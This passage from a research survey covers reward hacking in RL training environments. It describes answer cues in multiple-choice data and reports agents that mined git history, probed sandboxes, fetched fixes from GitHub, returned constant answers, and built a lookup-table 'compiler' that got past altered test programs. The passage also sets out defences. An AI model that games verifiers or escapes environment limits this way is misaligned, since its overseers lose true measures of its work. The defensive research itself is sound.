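The two-option version leaks too. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answer text, such as length, hedging and number of negations. Without the question, it told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Most of the signal comes from negation. The project page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. Some of this difference is natural in a test about misconceptions, where the truth is often "no".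 But a model can still score well by choosing "no" answers, which is not what the test is meant to measure.

### Distractors that are too easy to reject

Ruling out a wrong option usually takes some knowledge, so elimination isn't always a shortcut. The trouble in RLVR is that a policy can earn the reward by elimination when its own reasoning about the question is wrong. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance that flawed reasoning still ends at the correct option as

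(1 − λ)s + λ/n.

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the policy's tendency to favour the correct option anyway because the distractors are unconvincing. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, flawed reasoning earns the reward 42.5% of the time with four options and 35% with ten. Keeping four options but writing better distractors, so that s falls to 0.2, lowers the rate to 22.5%.

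To test the effect of distractor strength, Guo and colleagues cut the ten-option questions of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro down to the correct answer and one distractor. They had a model answer each question repeatedly and measured a distractor's strength as its share of the model's wrong answers. They then trained the same model on questions with the weakest, a random, or the strongest distractor, and tested it on ten-option questions, with scores given as percentages.

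| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and weakest | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| Correct and random | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Correct and strongest | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| All ten | 58.6 | 50.1 |

Weak distractors clearly hurt training. Policies trained on them soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt, and GRPO gets no training signal from such questions. The policies' responses also became shorter. The strongest distractors beat random ones by less than a point, so the result supports avoiding weak distractors more than it supports searching for the strongest.

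Guo and colleagues also built a procedure in which a language model repeatedly writes new distractors and the ones the policy tends to pick are kept. Compared with training on the original medical exam questions, the procedure raised the average score on five medical tests from 40.9% to 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 49.5% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a sample of annotated responses, the share that earned the reward despite flawed reasoning fell from 26% to 11%. However, the distractor the policy is most likely to pick may be correct. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the generator at some point proposed the gold answer under another name, such as thiamine for vitamin B1, and a separate check had to catch it.

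Harder options may not stop models that reason at length from exploiting them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared models' accuracy with and without the options. A model that solves a share A of the questions unaided and guesses the rest should score A + (1 − A)/k with k options, so a model that solves 60% should score 70% with four. When reasoning models could see the options while they reasoned, they gained substantially more than guessing would explain. Making the options harder did not reliably reduce the gain, and for some models increased it.

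### Where models put the answer

A language model that writes a whole question also places the correct answer among the options. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option questions about school subjects and news articles, and five vision-language models write questions about pictures. All of them favoured some positions. Llama-3.1-8B put the correct answer first in 47.9% of its questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 11.2%. A policy trained on the Llama questions could get nearly twice the expected reward of random guessing by always choosing the first option.

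Removing the letters A to D made nine of the ten text models put the correct answer first more often, with DeepSeek-Reasoner rising from 28.5% to 55.2%. Tang and colleagues could also partly predict the answer's position from a model's internal activations on the question, before it had written any options. Asking models to spread correct answers evenly across positions helped the larger reasoning models most.

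A simpler remedy is for designers to shuffle the options with a program after the model writes them. This completely removes the position cue but leaves any cues in the text of the options.

### Options from two different writers

MMLU, another collection of exam questions, has four options per question. MMLU-Pro raises that to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing extra wrong options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing scores 10%.

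Six more distractors should have made guessing much harder, but the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4 Turbo's writing. If it discarded all six machine-written options and did as well on the remaining four as it did on MMLU, it would score 39%. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, and the two benchmarks also differ in their questions. Having one writer for everything doesn't solve the problem. The score was 61% on a version of MMLU in which a language model wrote the questions and all the options, so language models must write correct and incorrect options differently.

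*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar construction to mass-produce RLVR tasks. GPT-5 takes a text that contains reasoning, such as a textbook solution or a forum proof, and cuts out a few important steps. The removed passage becomes the gold answer. GPT-5 then writes at least ten distractors, with instructions to match the passage in style and length. The resulting dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, has more than 700,000 items in mathematics, code and science.

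With only three options, most of the mathematics items were too easy, because the model looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing steps. Lu and colleagues settled on nine options, which led to a mixture of right and wrong attempts on over 70% of these items. Training on the dataset raised the average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had stopped improving on older data, by another 2.27 points across 15 benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks are not multiple-choice, so the model must have learned something besides tricks with options, though it could have learned some of those too.

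### Auditing GooseReason

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, starts from the premise that the gold options in GooseReason are human text and the distractors are machine text. If the two kinds of text differ in style, a policy could find the answer by looking for the human one. Xin measured five features that ignore meaning:

- the share of rare words,
- how much word length varies,
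- how much sentence length varies,
- the entropy of the characters, which is higher when a text uses them more evenly, and
- how far the mix of parts of speech departs from a reference mix.

Two classifiers, gradient-boosted decision trees and logistic regression, were then used to distinguish gold options from distractors. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random gold option above a random distractor, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

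| Domain | Options | AUROC, boosted trees | AUROC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 101,926 | 0.584 | 0.598 |
| Science | 102,414 | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Code | 111,159 | 0.416 | 0.503 |
| All | 315,499 | 0.562 | 0.551 |

An overall figure of 0.562 is low, but a policy could still use the scores to beat chance. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a policy that always picked the highest-scoring of four options would be right about 31% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

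To find out why code was different, Xin inspected ten code items. In every one, the distractor was a copy of the gold code with one small fault, such as "<" changed to ">". The two versions had nearly identical statistics, so the classifiers had little to learn from.

That explains a score of 0.5, but 0.416 is too far below it to be chance with so many options. The way Xin split the data may be responsible. If options from the same item landed in both the training set and the test set, a gold option in the test set would have only distractors as close matches in the training set, so the trees would tend to classify it as a distractor. A distractor in the test set would usually have the gold option among its close matches, so the trees would be more likely to classify it as gold. Boosted trees can memorise these small groups of similar options and logistic regression can't, which fits its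 score of 0.503. Namjoo and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping both answers to a question on the same side of the split.

Copies with one fault may also have the same leak as RAVEN. If each distractor changes a different part of the gold code, the gold code is the option that shares most with the rest, and a majority vote at each position would find it. Xin's features describe one option at a time, so they can't detect this. Code could therefore be the leakiest domain in the table, even though it looks the cleanest. Running the majority vote on the code questions would be an easy way to check.

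The premise about human text is also doubtful. Lu and colleagues took their code problems from part of another dataset where a teacher model had written the solutions, so the gold code is machine text too. For science they used *MegaScience* (2025), whose pipeline extracts answers from documents and prompts a language model to refine them. For mathematics they used a dataset from *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025), which lists "solution rewriting" among the steps that better models would improve. Xin's classifiers may therefore have been comparing two kinds of machine text for much of the data, which could explain the faint signal.

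### Detectable is not the same as exploited

A classifier that beats chance shows that a leak is *detectable*. To find out whether a policy *exploits* it, Xin trained a second policy on data without the leak. This *matched control* works as follows:

1. A language model paraphrases every option, gold and distractor alike, and the order of the options stays the same. In code, it changes only variable names, formatting and comments, so that the planted faults survive.
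2. One policy trains on the original items and the other on the paraphrased ones, with 1,000 items per domain and identical settings.
3. Both policies take 900 new items in three versions. The original version is unchanged. The neutralised version has only paraphrased options. The adversarial version is the same as the neutralised one, except that one distractor has its original wording back.

The *exploitation gap* is then

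gap = accuracy(neutralised) − accuracy(adversarial).

A policy that has learned to look for unparaphrased text should choose the restored distractor. If training on the original data teaches this shortcut, the first policy's gap should be larger than the control's.

| Policy trained on | Original | Neutralised | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
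| Paraphrased items | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The gap was slightly smaller for the policy trained on the original items. Xin concludes that the leak was not exploited under this training budget, but acknowledges that the budget was modest and that each policy was trained only once.

The result rules out very little. With 900 items, a single accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the 0.6-point difference between the two gaps is well within the noise. On the original version, both policies scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They scored below 25% on the other two versions, which suggests another problem, such as replies that the scoring program couldn't read.

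Neither policy had much opportunity to learn anything, including a shortcut. Training lasted 60 steps with a batch of eight, so each policy saw at most 480 of its 3,000 training items, with two attempts at each. If each attempt succeeds independently a quarter of the time, both attempts earn the same reward on about 62% of items, and those items give GRPO no learning signal. Xin also switched off the model's reasoning and limited its replies to 16 tokens. With no room to work out an answer, the policy should be more likely to learn a shortcut, but only if training lasts long enough for it to find one.

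In mathematics, both policies had a small negative gap, −0.033 for the policy trained on original items and −0.027 for the control. Xin attributes this to the domain rather than to noise, because the two policies were trained separately and had similar gaps. But both started from the same model and were tested on the same 300 mathematics items, so an unlucky sample would have affected both.

The adversarial test also has a flaw that longer training would not fix. The restored distractor has GPT-5's wording, like every distractor in the original data. A policy that had learned to avoid GPT-5's style would be no more likely to choose this option, and might be less likely to. Its gap could therefore be small or negative even if it relied heavily on the leak. A fair test would use a wrong option written in the style of the gold options.

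Another comparison from Xin's figures avoids this flaw. A policy that exploits the leak should lose more accuracy than the control when every option is paraphrased. The policy trained on original items lost 7.1 points and the control lost 6.6, which again gives no sign of exploitation. But even perfect use of the five features would add only about six points on four-option items, and an experiment this small could easily miss partial use.

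Using a similar design with a better test, Namjoo and colleagues did find that classifiers exploited surface cues in TruthfulQA. They trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models to tell true answers from false ones. They used either all 790 question pairs, a random 476 of them, or 476 chosen so that the six surface features hardly predicted which answer was true. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs that reversed the cues, so that the false answer opened with a negation, hedged and ran longer, while the true answer was a bare statement.

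The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on these pairs after training on all the data, where guessing scores 50%. It scored 45.0% after training on the balanced subset but averaged 24.2% after training on a random subset, so the improvement did not come from having less data. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly with the balanced data. On another 131 pairs with natural wording, none of the nine changed significantly.

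That leak was stronger than GooseReason's, with an AUROC of 0.715. The classifiers also learned directly from labelled answers, so a policy trained with RLVR may not behave the same way. But the result does show that a matched control can reveal exploitation when the test puts the cue on the wrong answer.

Xin could check the experiment's sensitivity by training a third policy on items with an obvious planted cue, such as a misspelled word in every gold option, and moving the misspelling to a distractor in the adversarial test. If that policy also showed no gap, the training would be too short or the test too insensitive to draw conclusions about a subtler cue.

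## How do agent environments expose their own solutions?

Unlike a multiple-choice item, which has to show the correct answer among its options, a coding environment can use hidden tests to check the agent's work without showing its gold patch. The patch often ends up within the agent's reach anyway, because designers usually need it to build the task and most tasks come from public software whose bugs somebody has already fixed.

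### Turning an old fix into a task

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on training a family of models, describes the usual way to build a coding task. The designer finds a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's code, and the *issue* it answers, such as a bug report. Git, the standard version-control program, stores a project's history as snapshots called *commits*. The designer returns the project to the *base commit*, a snapshot from before the fix, gives the agent the issue, and rewards any patch that passes the hidden tests. Before using a task, Xiaomi's team checks that the tests covering the bug fail without the gold patch (the fix from the pull request) and pass with it, and that the results stay the same over eight reruns.

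Other tasks start from working code. A designer can insert a bug and ask the agent to repair it, or describe an existing feature and ask the agent to write it. In every case, the correct code exists before the task does.

Sometimes even the task description comes from the answer. When an issue is too vague, Xiaomi's team has a language model write a new one from the gold patch and the surrounding code, with instructions to leave out implementation details that could reveal the solution. This is hard to get right, since even naming the faulty function reveals part of the solution.

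### What stays in the repository

Returning a project to an old commit doesn't delete its later history. A branch is only a named pointer to a commit. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that moving or deleting the pointer leaves the commits in storage until Git clears them out, by default after a grace period. An agent working at the base commit may therefore be able to read the fix and its author's explanation. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real bugs, caught agents searching the history for later versions of the code.

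Zarov and colleagues found the same kind of leftover solutions in several public training sets that they used for Avalon-M1. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE had kept each project's full history, including the fix. In about a fifth of a set of MiMo coding tasks (519 of 2,698), the finished implementation was still on the main branch. SWE-smith, which inserts bugs into working code, had left each bug as an uncommitted change, so comparing the code with the last commit in Git showed exactly where the bug was, and discarding the change restored the correct code. The team now rebuilds each repository so that nothing later than the task's own commit is reachable.

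Building the software leaves traces of the fix outside the version history. To check that the tests pass, designers have to apply the gold patch, and if they then build the project, the compiled files contain the fix. Restoring the buggy source doesn't remove those files, or the logs and test output from the check. Installing a project can also put a second copy elsewhere on the system, and package managers keep more copies in their caches. A decompilation environment that Zarov and colleagues audited had a similar leak. The agent has to reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the build could include the original source file.

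In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward agents can get from such copies. Their agents had to write whole features, but some recovered the code from build directories, duplicate source folders, package archives or caches. In one early run, agents did this in 12.33% of all trajectories on these tasks and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. In a screening round, a model failed all eight attempts on about 83% of the tasks. When honest successes are that rare, a modest amount of copying can make up a large share of the behaviour that training reinforces. The team responded by removing the revealing history, build files, installed copies and duplicate folders.

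### Feedback that names the hidden tests

An environment can also reveal part of the solution in its replies, as many of the 60 leaking environments in the Avalon-M1 audit did. In SWE-rebench V2, every failed submission returned the name and status of each hidden test. Programmers usually name a test after the behaviour it checks, so a name like "rejects an empty header" would reveal a requirement that may not appear in the issue. The statuses would show which requirements the agent's patch still missed.

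Zarov and colleagues now return only correctness, scores and counts. An agent that can submit repeatedly can still learn from a rising count, but the count doesn't describe what the tests check. Several other environments had placed the hidden tests where the agent could find them. They now copy the tests in when the agent submits and delete them afterwards.

An agent with access to the tests can pass them without writing a general solution. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tools company Cursor, describes an agent that obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the error message the tests required.

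### Closing one route and opening another

After Zarov and colleagues cleaned the history in OpenSWE, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and about 87% of the total reward. The two groups may have had different tasks, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the benefit of fetching. If agents mostly went online when they were stuck, the gap understates that benefit. In SWE-rebench V2, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect rewards.

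The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar shift in the later stages of reinforcement learning, when the model found new ways to get the fix, such as reconnecting its local repository to GitHub. The developers added a filter that blocks any command containing both a repository link and a network tool, and returns an explanation to the agent. After inspecting trajectories by hand, they reported that the filter had effectively eliminated the behaviour.

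A filter like this can miss routes that don't go through a repository link. Zarov and colleagues found one in tasks written in the language Go, where the public package service also supplies later versions of the project the agent is supposed to repair, along with copies of that project under other owners' names. Cutting off the network entirely would solve this, but many environments need it to install dependencies, and some tasks require downloads. The team therefore uses one set of network rules during setup and a stricter set once the agent starts, including a ban on the task's own project.

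*MiMo-V2.6* illustrates five patterns of retrieval, each with one attempt at a real bug:

| What the agent did | Bug it was supposed to fix |
|---|---|
| Installed a newer release and read its source | pytest: failed imports on Windows |
| Downloaded the corrected file | Astropy: a misleading error message |
| Copied the whole current project | Matplotlib: hidden axis labels that reappeared |
| Read the discussion and history of the bug | Django: a form field that ignored its required parts |
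| Checked which newer releases existed | Sphinx: a spurious return type in documentation |

The last pattern is only a first step towards copying. All five depend on the fix being public, so cleaning the local repository does not prevent them.

Xiaomi's cleanup covers both sources. The team deletes build logs, test output, leftover patches and compiled project files, and clears caches inside and outside the repository. It keeps the third-party packages the agent needs to rebuild the project offline. It also keeps Git history only up to the base commit, isolates the container from the network, and tells the agent not to retrieve existing solutions. An attacking agent then found many routes this cleanup had missed, and the team repaired and retested the environments until the attacks failed.

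That record is hard to reconcile with the 519 MiMo tasks that still had the implementation on a branch. Xiaomi released some of its environments publicly, and the audited tasks may have come from that release. If so, either the cleanup missed some released tasks or something in the packaging put the solutions back. Gui also cites a post by the evaluation company Vals AI, "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer".

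Deleting traces of the solution works only if the designer knows every place to look. It is safer to start with an empty environment and add only what the task needs. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another coding model, describes doing this for ProgramBench, where a fresh container holds only a compiled program and its documentation. Bug repair needs more material, including the source code and its dependencies, so for those tasks the developers trim the Git history and block attempts to retrieve existing solutions. Some command-line tasks need that history, so the developers leave it in place and check each command before it runs.

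### What models do when nothing leaks

Gui tested whether models look for a fix even when the environment doesn't contain one. Gui removed all later commits, and the agents had no network access and could read files but not change them. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and Gui chose ones on which rewards had varied across repeated attempts. Eight models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax each tried every task three times, for a total of 480 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 was a baseline.

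Gui sorted suspicious actions into three levels of severity:

- **Low:** looking for later commits through ordinary history commands, or trying to fetch the fix online.
- **High:** searching Git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to.
- **Critical:** searching the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

At least one model did something on this list in 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two tasks were tiny edits, fixing a malformed email address and adding a missing file-type label. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, 43 of the 80 model-task pairs were flagged. The two MiniMax models were each flagged on nine of the ten tasks, and Kimi K2.7 on one. A pair counts if any of its three attempts was flagged, so the share of flagged attempts could be much lower.

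Some of the models' reasoning leaves little doubt that they were looking for the solution. While working on a kernel bug, a DeepSeek model wrote that benchmark builders often copy a repository at the base commit and that the fix might still be present, then searched for it. Other flags are weaker evidence. Kimi K2.7's only flag on those ten tasks came from checking installed packages in a task about a build failure, which Gui concedes was ordinary engineering. The same could be said of package queries in a kernel task about a package dependency.

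Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged only for the same package check, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models have overcome an earlier habit of reward hacking. Jain's audit of the same model suggests otherwise. In 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro with web access and unsealed Git history, the model found the published fix online in 57% and in the history in 9%. In 63% of its successful attempts, it retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. The two studies used different prompts, tools and tasks, any of which might explain the contrast, but a model that doesn't reward hack in a sealed environment may still look up the fix when it is available.

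When Jain sealed the history and restricted the network, Claude's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. If 63% of Claude's original successes relied on retrieval, they contributed about 55 points of its score, but Claude lost only 14 when the environment was sealed. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. The policy in OpenSWE, by contrast, earned almost nothing when it didn't fetch the fix.

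### Answers from the future

When an environment sets a repository to an old commit, anything newer in the environment can reveal what happened after that commit. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq, using the copy installed on the system. The designers had built the environment after the bug was fixed, so the installed copy worked correctly. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

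Forecasting and trading tasks have the same problem more directly. Zarov and colleagues count any data dated after the agent's first decision as a leak. A designer can enforce this rule for files and websites by checking dates, but not for the model's memory. In their cricket-betting environment, the policy's small edge over the market may have come from memory. That edge would be lucrative, since winning 61.8% of bets that each paid fair odds for a 57.5% chance would return a profit of about 7.5% on the money staked.

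The edge could also come from skill at finding mispriced matches. Testing the policy on matches played after its training data ended would help distinguish skill from memory, because the policy could not have memorized those results. If the edge disappeared on those matches, that would suggest it came from memory.

### When looking up a fix is competent work

A professional developer with a bug to fix would normally check whether a newer release had already fixed it, since writing a new patch could be a waste of time. But the same search defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to measure whether a model can work out the repair. Jain also makes this distinction, noting that broad access may be part of a test of how well agents use the context around a real codebase.

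Researchers disagree about what counts as an exploit. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) measures hacking attempts by counting keywords, one of which is a common command for listing commits on all branches. Gui treats the same command as ordinary engineering. Gui also accepts a fix that the model remembers from training, while *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts code written from memory as an exploit. Attempt rates from different studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

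Ludwig and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agents' use of exploits. They ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 real bugs, after removing later commits from the repositories. The default prompt neither allowed nor prohibited looking up solutions. A second prompt told the agent to work independently, without published fixes, later commits or memorised solutions. The figures below give the percentage of runs in which the agent attempted an exploit, followed by the percentage in which it solved the task.

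| Model | Default prompt, network on | Default prompt, network off | Independence prompt, network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7 / 80.6 | 58.7 / 71.2 | 14.2 / 73.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7 / 87.7 | 83.3 / 75.1 | 9.8 / 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1 / 89.6 | 91.0 / 76.9 | 13.8 / 76.9 |

Turning off the network hardly changed how often the models tried to look up solutions, but it made them less successful. The independence prompt stopped most attempts even with the network on, and lowered scores to about the same level as turning the network off. Much of the lookup under the default prompt therefore seems to have happened because the models hadn't been told it wasn't allowed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, the prompt cut the rate of attempts from 55.5–89.1% to 0.9–10.3%. Scores changed less there because agents had seldom solved those tasks through an exploit.

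These rates depend on automated judges. The same three language models that had attempted the tasks read each trajectory and decided by majority vote. Human reviewers checked a sample from one of the models and agreed with the judges on 87.8% of decisions about attempts. The ban on memorised solutions is also harder to follow than the others, because a model may be unable to tell whether it is remembering a fix or working one out.

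A clear instruction settles whether looking up the fix breaks the rules, but it doesn't change what the verifier rewards. Ludwig and colleagues tested models that had already been trained. During reinforcement learning, a policy that ignores the instruction and copies the fix would still pass the hidden tests and earn the reward. Xiaomi's team therefore also sets the reward to zero for trajectories in which its grader confirms hacking.

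## What can be earned from skewed answers and predictable inputs?

An environment that stores no solutions to copy can still reward an agent that hasn't done the work. If most of the answers are the same, the agent can give that answer every time, and if it can predict the inputs, it can return answers from a lookup table. Zarov and colleagues had to repair the first problem in 16 of their environments and the second in two.

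### One answer for everything

In one of these environments, agents wrote a graphics driver. Some test cases required the driver to compile a *shader*, a small program for a graphics chip, and the expected result was failure in 93% of the visible cases of this kind. The three best drivers scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from a compile function that always reported failure. That function therefore contributed roughly 0.6, while the best driver that didn't exploit the tests scored 0.37 in total.

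In another environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers run. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, or 75% of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly that score. Separately written interpreters would rarely get the same score, so Zarov and colleagues treat a large cluster at one score as a likely sign of a constant answer.

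Some floors come from how the score is scaled. Suppose a task that asks for a number is scored from 0, for an average error of 10, to 1, for an average error of 2. If always predicting the mean gives an average error of 4, that strategy scores 0.75. Zarov and colleagues found this fault in several machine-learning tasks and rescaled the scores so that the trivial predictor gets 0.

A fixed rule can earn as much as a fixed answer. In a chemistry task, agents had to name the starting materials for a given product, and the grader compared the structure of their proposal with that of the true materials. Because a product shares most of its structure with its starting materials, submitting the product itself scored 0.67, while genuine but wrong attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

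A constant answer can also pass because the verifier checks too little. One specification in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, written in the Dafny language, required only that the program's result be zero or more, so a program that just returned 0 earned full reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, describes a similar case. The tests for a faulty sorting program checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg, an older program-repair system, made the program return an empty list.

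The Dafny policy's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 during training. Nobody knows how much of that gain came from constants and leaked helper functions, because the evidence for both comes from only five prompts whose outputs the training run logged. In a second run, on tasks filtered for faithful specifications, the reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097. The difference between the runs doesn't show how much constants and leaked helpers contributed, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the second set drew on more sources.

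### Why training settles on a constant

Suppose each item asks for a single verdict, "pass" or "fail", and a new policy answers "fail" half the time regardless of the item. GRPO pushes the policy towards "fail" on items where "fail" is correct, and equally hard towards "pass" on the others. If "fail" is correct on 93% of the items, the policy gets 93 pushes towards "fail" for every 7 towards "pass", and it will drift towards always answering "fail" unless it soon learns to tell the items apart. Similarly, if the correct option in a multiple-choice set usually comes first, the policy can drift towards always choosing the first option.

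*Critique to Verify* (2025) describes this kind of reward hacking in a model trained to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. It appeared when the training data was unbalanced, and sampling correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers stopped it. With equal numbers, the training updates toward always giving the same verdict cancel out the updates away from it.

Under GRPO, increasing the reward for the rarer verdict has no effect. Multiplying every reward on an item by ten also multiplies the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so the weight each answer gets in the update doesn't change. A designer has to balance the items instead, or apply the extra weight after the division.

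*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows how much it matters that one answer works on many items, using an experiment small enough to track exactly. The researchers trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 shared one, the average after training was 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so this wasn't a clear increase. With the same shared answer and three times the learning rate, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

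Li and colleagues trace the difference to the shared weights. Training on a problem that accepts an answer makes that answer more likely on the other problems, and training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. When they gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered. Under some simplifying assumptions, they show that an answer becomes more likely relative to the correct one roughly when the share of problems accepting it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. By that rule, training would keep reinforcing an answer that works on 93% of problems until the policy passed more than 93% of them. Li and colleagues warn that the rule doesn't predict where training ends up.

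### Scoring rules that pay nothing for guessing

When an agent submits a program that the grader runs on many cases, the designer can change how the score combines them. Zarov and colleagues use *Youden's J* for tasks with two verdicts:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In the shader task, sensitivity is the share of faulty shaders the driver rejects, and specificity is the share of valid shaders it compiles. A driver that fails on every shader has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, even though it is right 93% of the time. The table compares this driver with a coin flip and a hypothetical driver that works but makes mistakes.

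| Driver | Faulty shaders rejected | Valid shaders compiled | Accuracy | Product of the two rates | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fail" | 100% | 0% | 93% | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Working, with mistakes | 90% | 70% | 88.6% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The working driver has lower accuracy than the constant. An agent that started with the constant and then tried to write a real compiler would see its score fall at first, which would give it a strong incentive to stop trying.

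Multiplying the two rates also gives zero to a program that always gives the same answer, but random guessing can still score above zero. In one of the environments, agents wrote cryptographic software that had to accept valid test inputs and reject invalid ones, and the grader multiplied the two pass rates within each group of tests. A program that ignores the input and rejects with probability q rejects a share q of the invalid inputs and accepts a share 1 − q of the valid ones. The product is q(1 − q), which reaches a quarter when q is one half. Youden's J for the same program is q + (1 − q) − 1, which is zero for every q.

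Zarov and colleagues simulated a guesser that flipped a coin for each input. It would have scored about 12,200, eight times the 1,500 that a partial reference implementation scored. This result was calculated, not observed in an agent during training.

Under Youden's J, guessing can earn a positive average score if the designer rounds negative values up to zero. In a group with one valid and one invalid input, flipping a coin for each gets both right a quarter of the time, for a J of 1, and both wrong a quarter of the time, for a J of −1. These cancel on average, but rounding the −1 up to 0 raises the average to a quarter. The effect shrinks in larger groups, and keeping negative scores removes it.

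When a suite has many trivial cases, Zarov and colleagues also scale the credit for those cases by the pass rate on the rest. They run stub programs through each grader, such as one that always passes and one that outputs nothing, and require every stub to score about zero.

### A compiler made of stored outputs

Balanced answers don't help if the agent knows the test inputs in advance. In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler, and the workspace deliberately included the test programs. It also included gcc, a standard C compiler, because the agents' compilers relied on it for the final steps of assembling and linking. An agent could therefore run gcc on every test program, record what each program should output, and submit a "compiler" that looked up the answers.

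The designers had anticipated this and graded each compiler on altered copies of the programs, with different variable names and spacing. One agent got around the alterations. Before storing a program in its table, it stripped out comments and spaces and replaced every name with the same placeholder. It then did the same to each program it had to compile, and looked up the result. A simple fragment shows why this works, and what defeats it:

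| Version of the fragment | What the table looks up | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| `int x = 5; return x;` | `int_=5;return_;` | Yes |
| `int total=5;  return total;` | `int_=5;return_;` | Yes |
| `int x = 0x5; return (x);;` | `int_=0x5;return(_);;` | No |

The agent's table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. This happened during training, so a policy update would have reinforced this behavior.

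Zarov and colleagues then tried changing a program's symbols without changing its meaning. They wrote constants in another form, added unnecessary parentheses and inserted empty statements, as in the last row. The table's failure rate rose from 0% to 98.6%.

These alterations break this table, but another agent could undo them by converting every constant to decimal and deleting extra parentheses. To do this reliably for many kinds of rewriting, it would have to parse the program, which is part of a compiler's work. Still, the designer would always be responding to the latest workaround. Zarov and colleagues call freshly generated programs the complete fix, because a table can't contain the output of a program that didn't exist when the agent built the table.

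Grading on fresh programs defeats the lookup table, but it doesn't stop a submission from passing the work to another compiler during grading. One agent's compiler produced programs that called gcc when they ran. The team therefore also rejects any build that can start other programs.

Inputs can also be predictable because the grader repeats them. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a task that timed a program for distributing work inside a neural network. The grader ran the program three times to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. To probe the benchmark, the team built an exploit that saved its results during the warm-up and could then return them in about 0.009 milliseconds without doing the computation. Another task reused one array for five timed runs of a sorting program, but the agent they audited did not exploit this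 and wrote a real sorting program. Both tasks need new inputs for each timed run.

### Inputs in a predictable order

Researchers encountered the same problem well before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts an experiment on simulated animals that had to learn to tell food from poison. The experimenters changed which objects were which in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answer into the animals' neural networks and each animal had to learn from the reward or punishment that followed eating.

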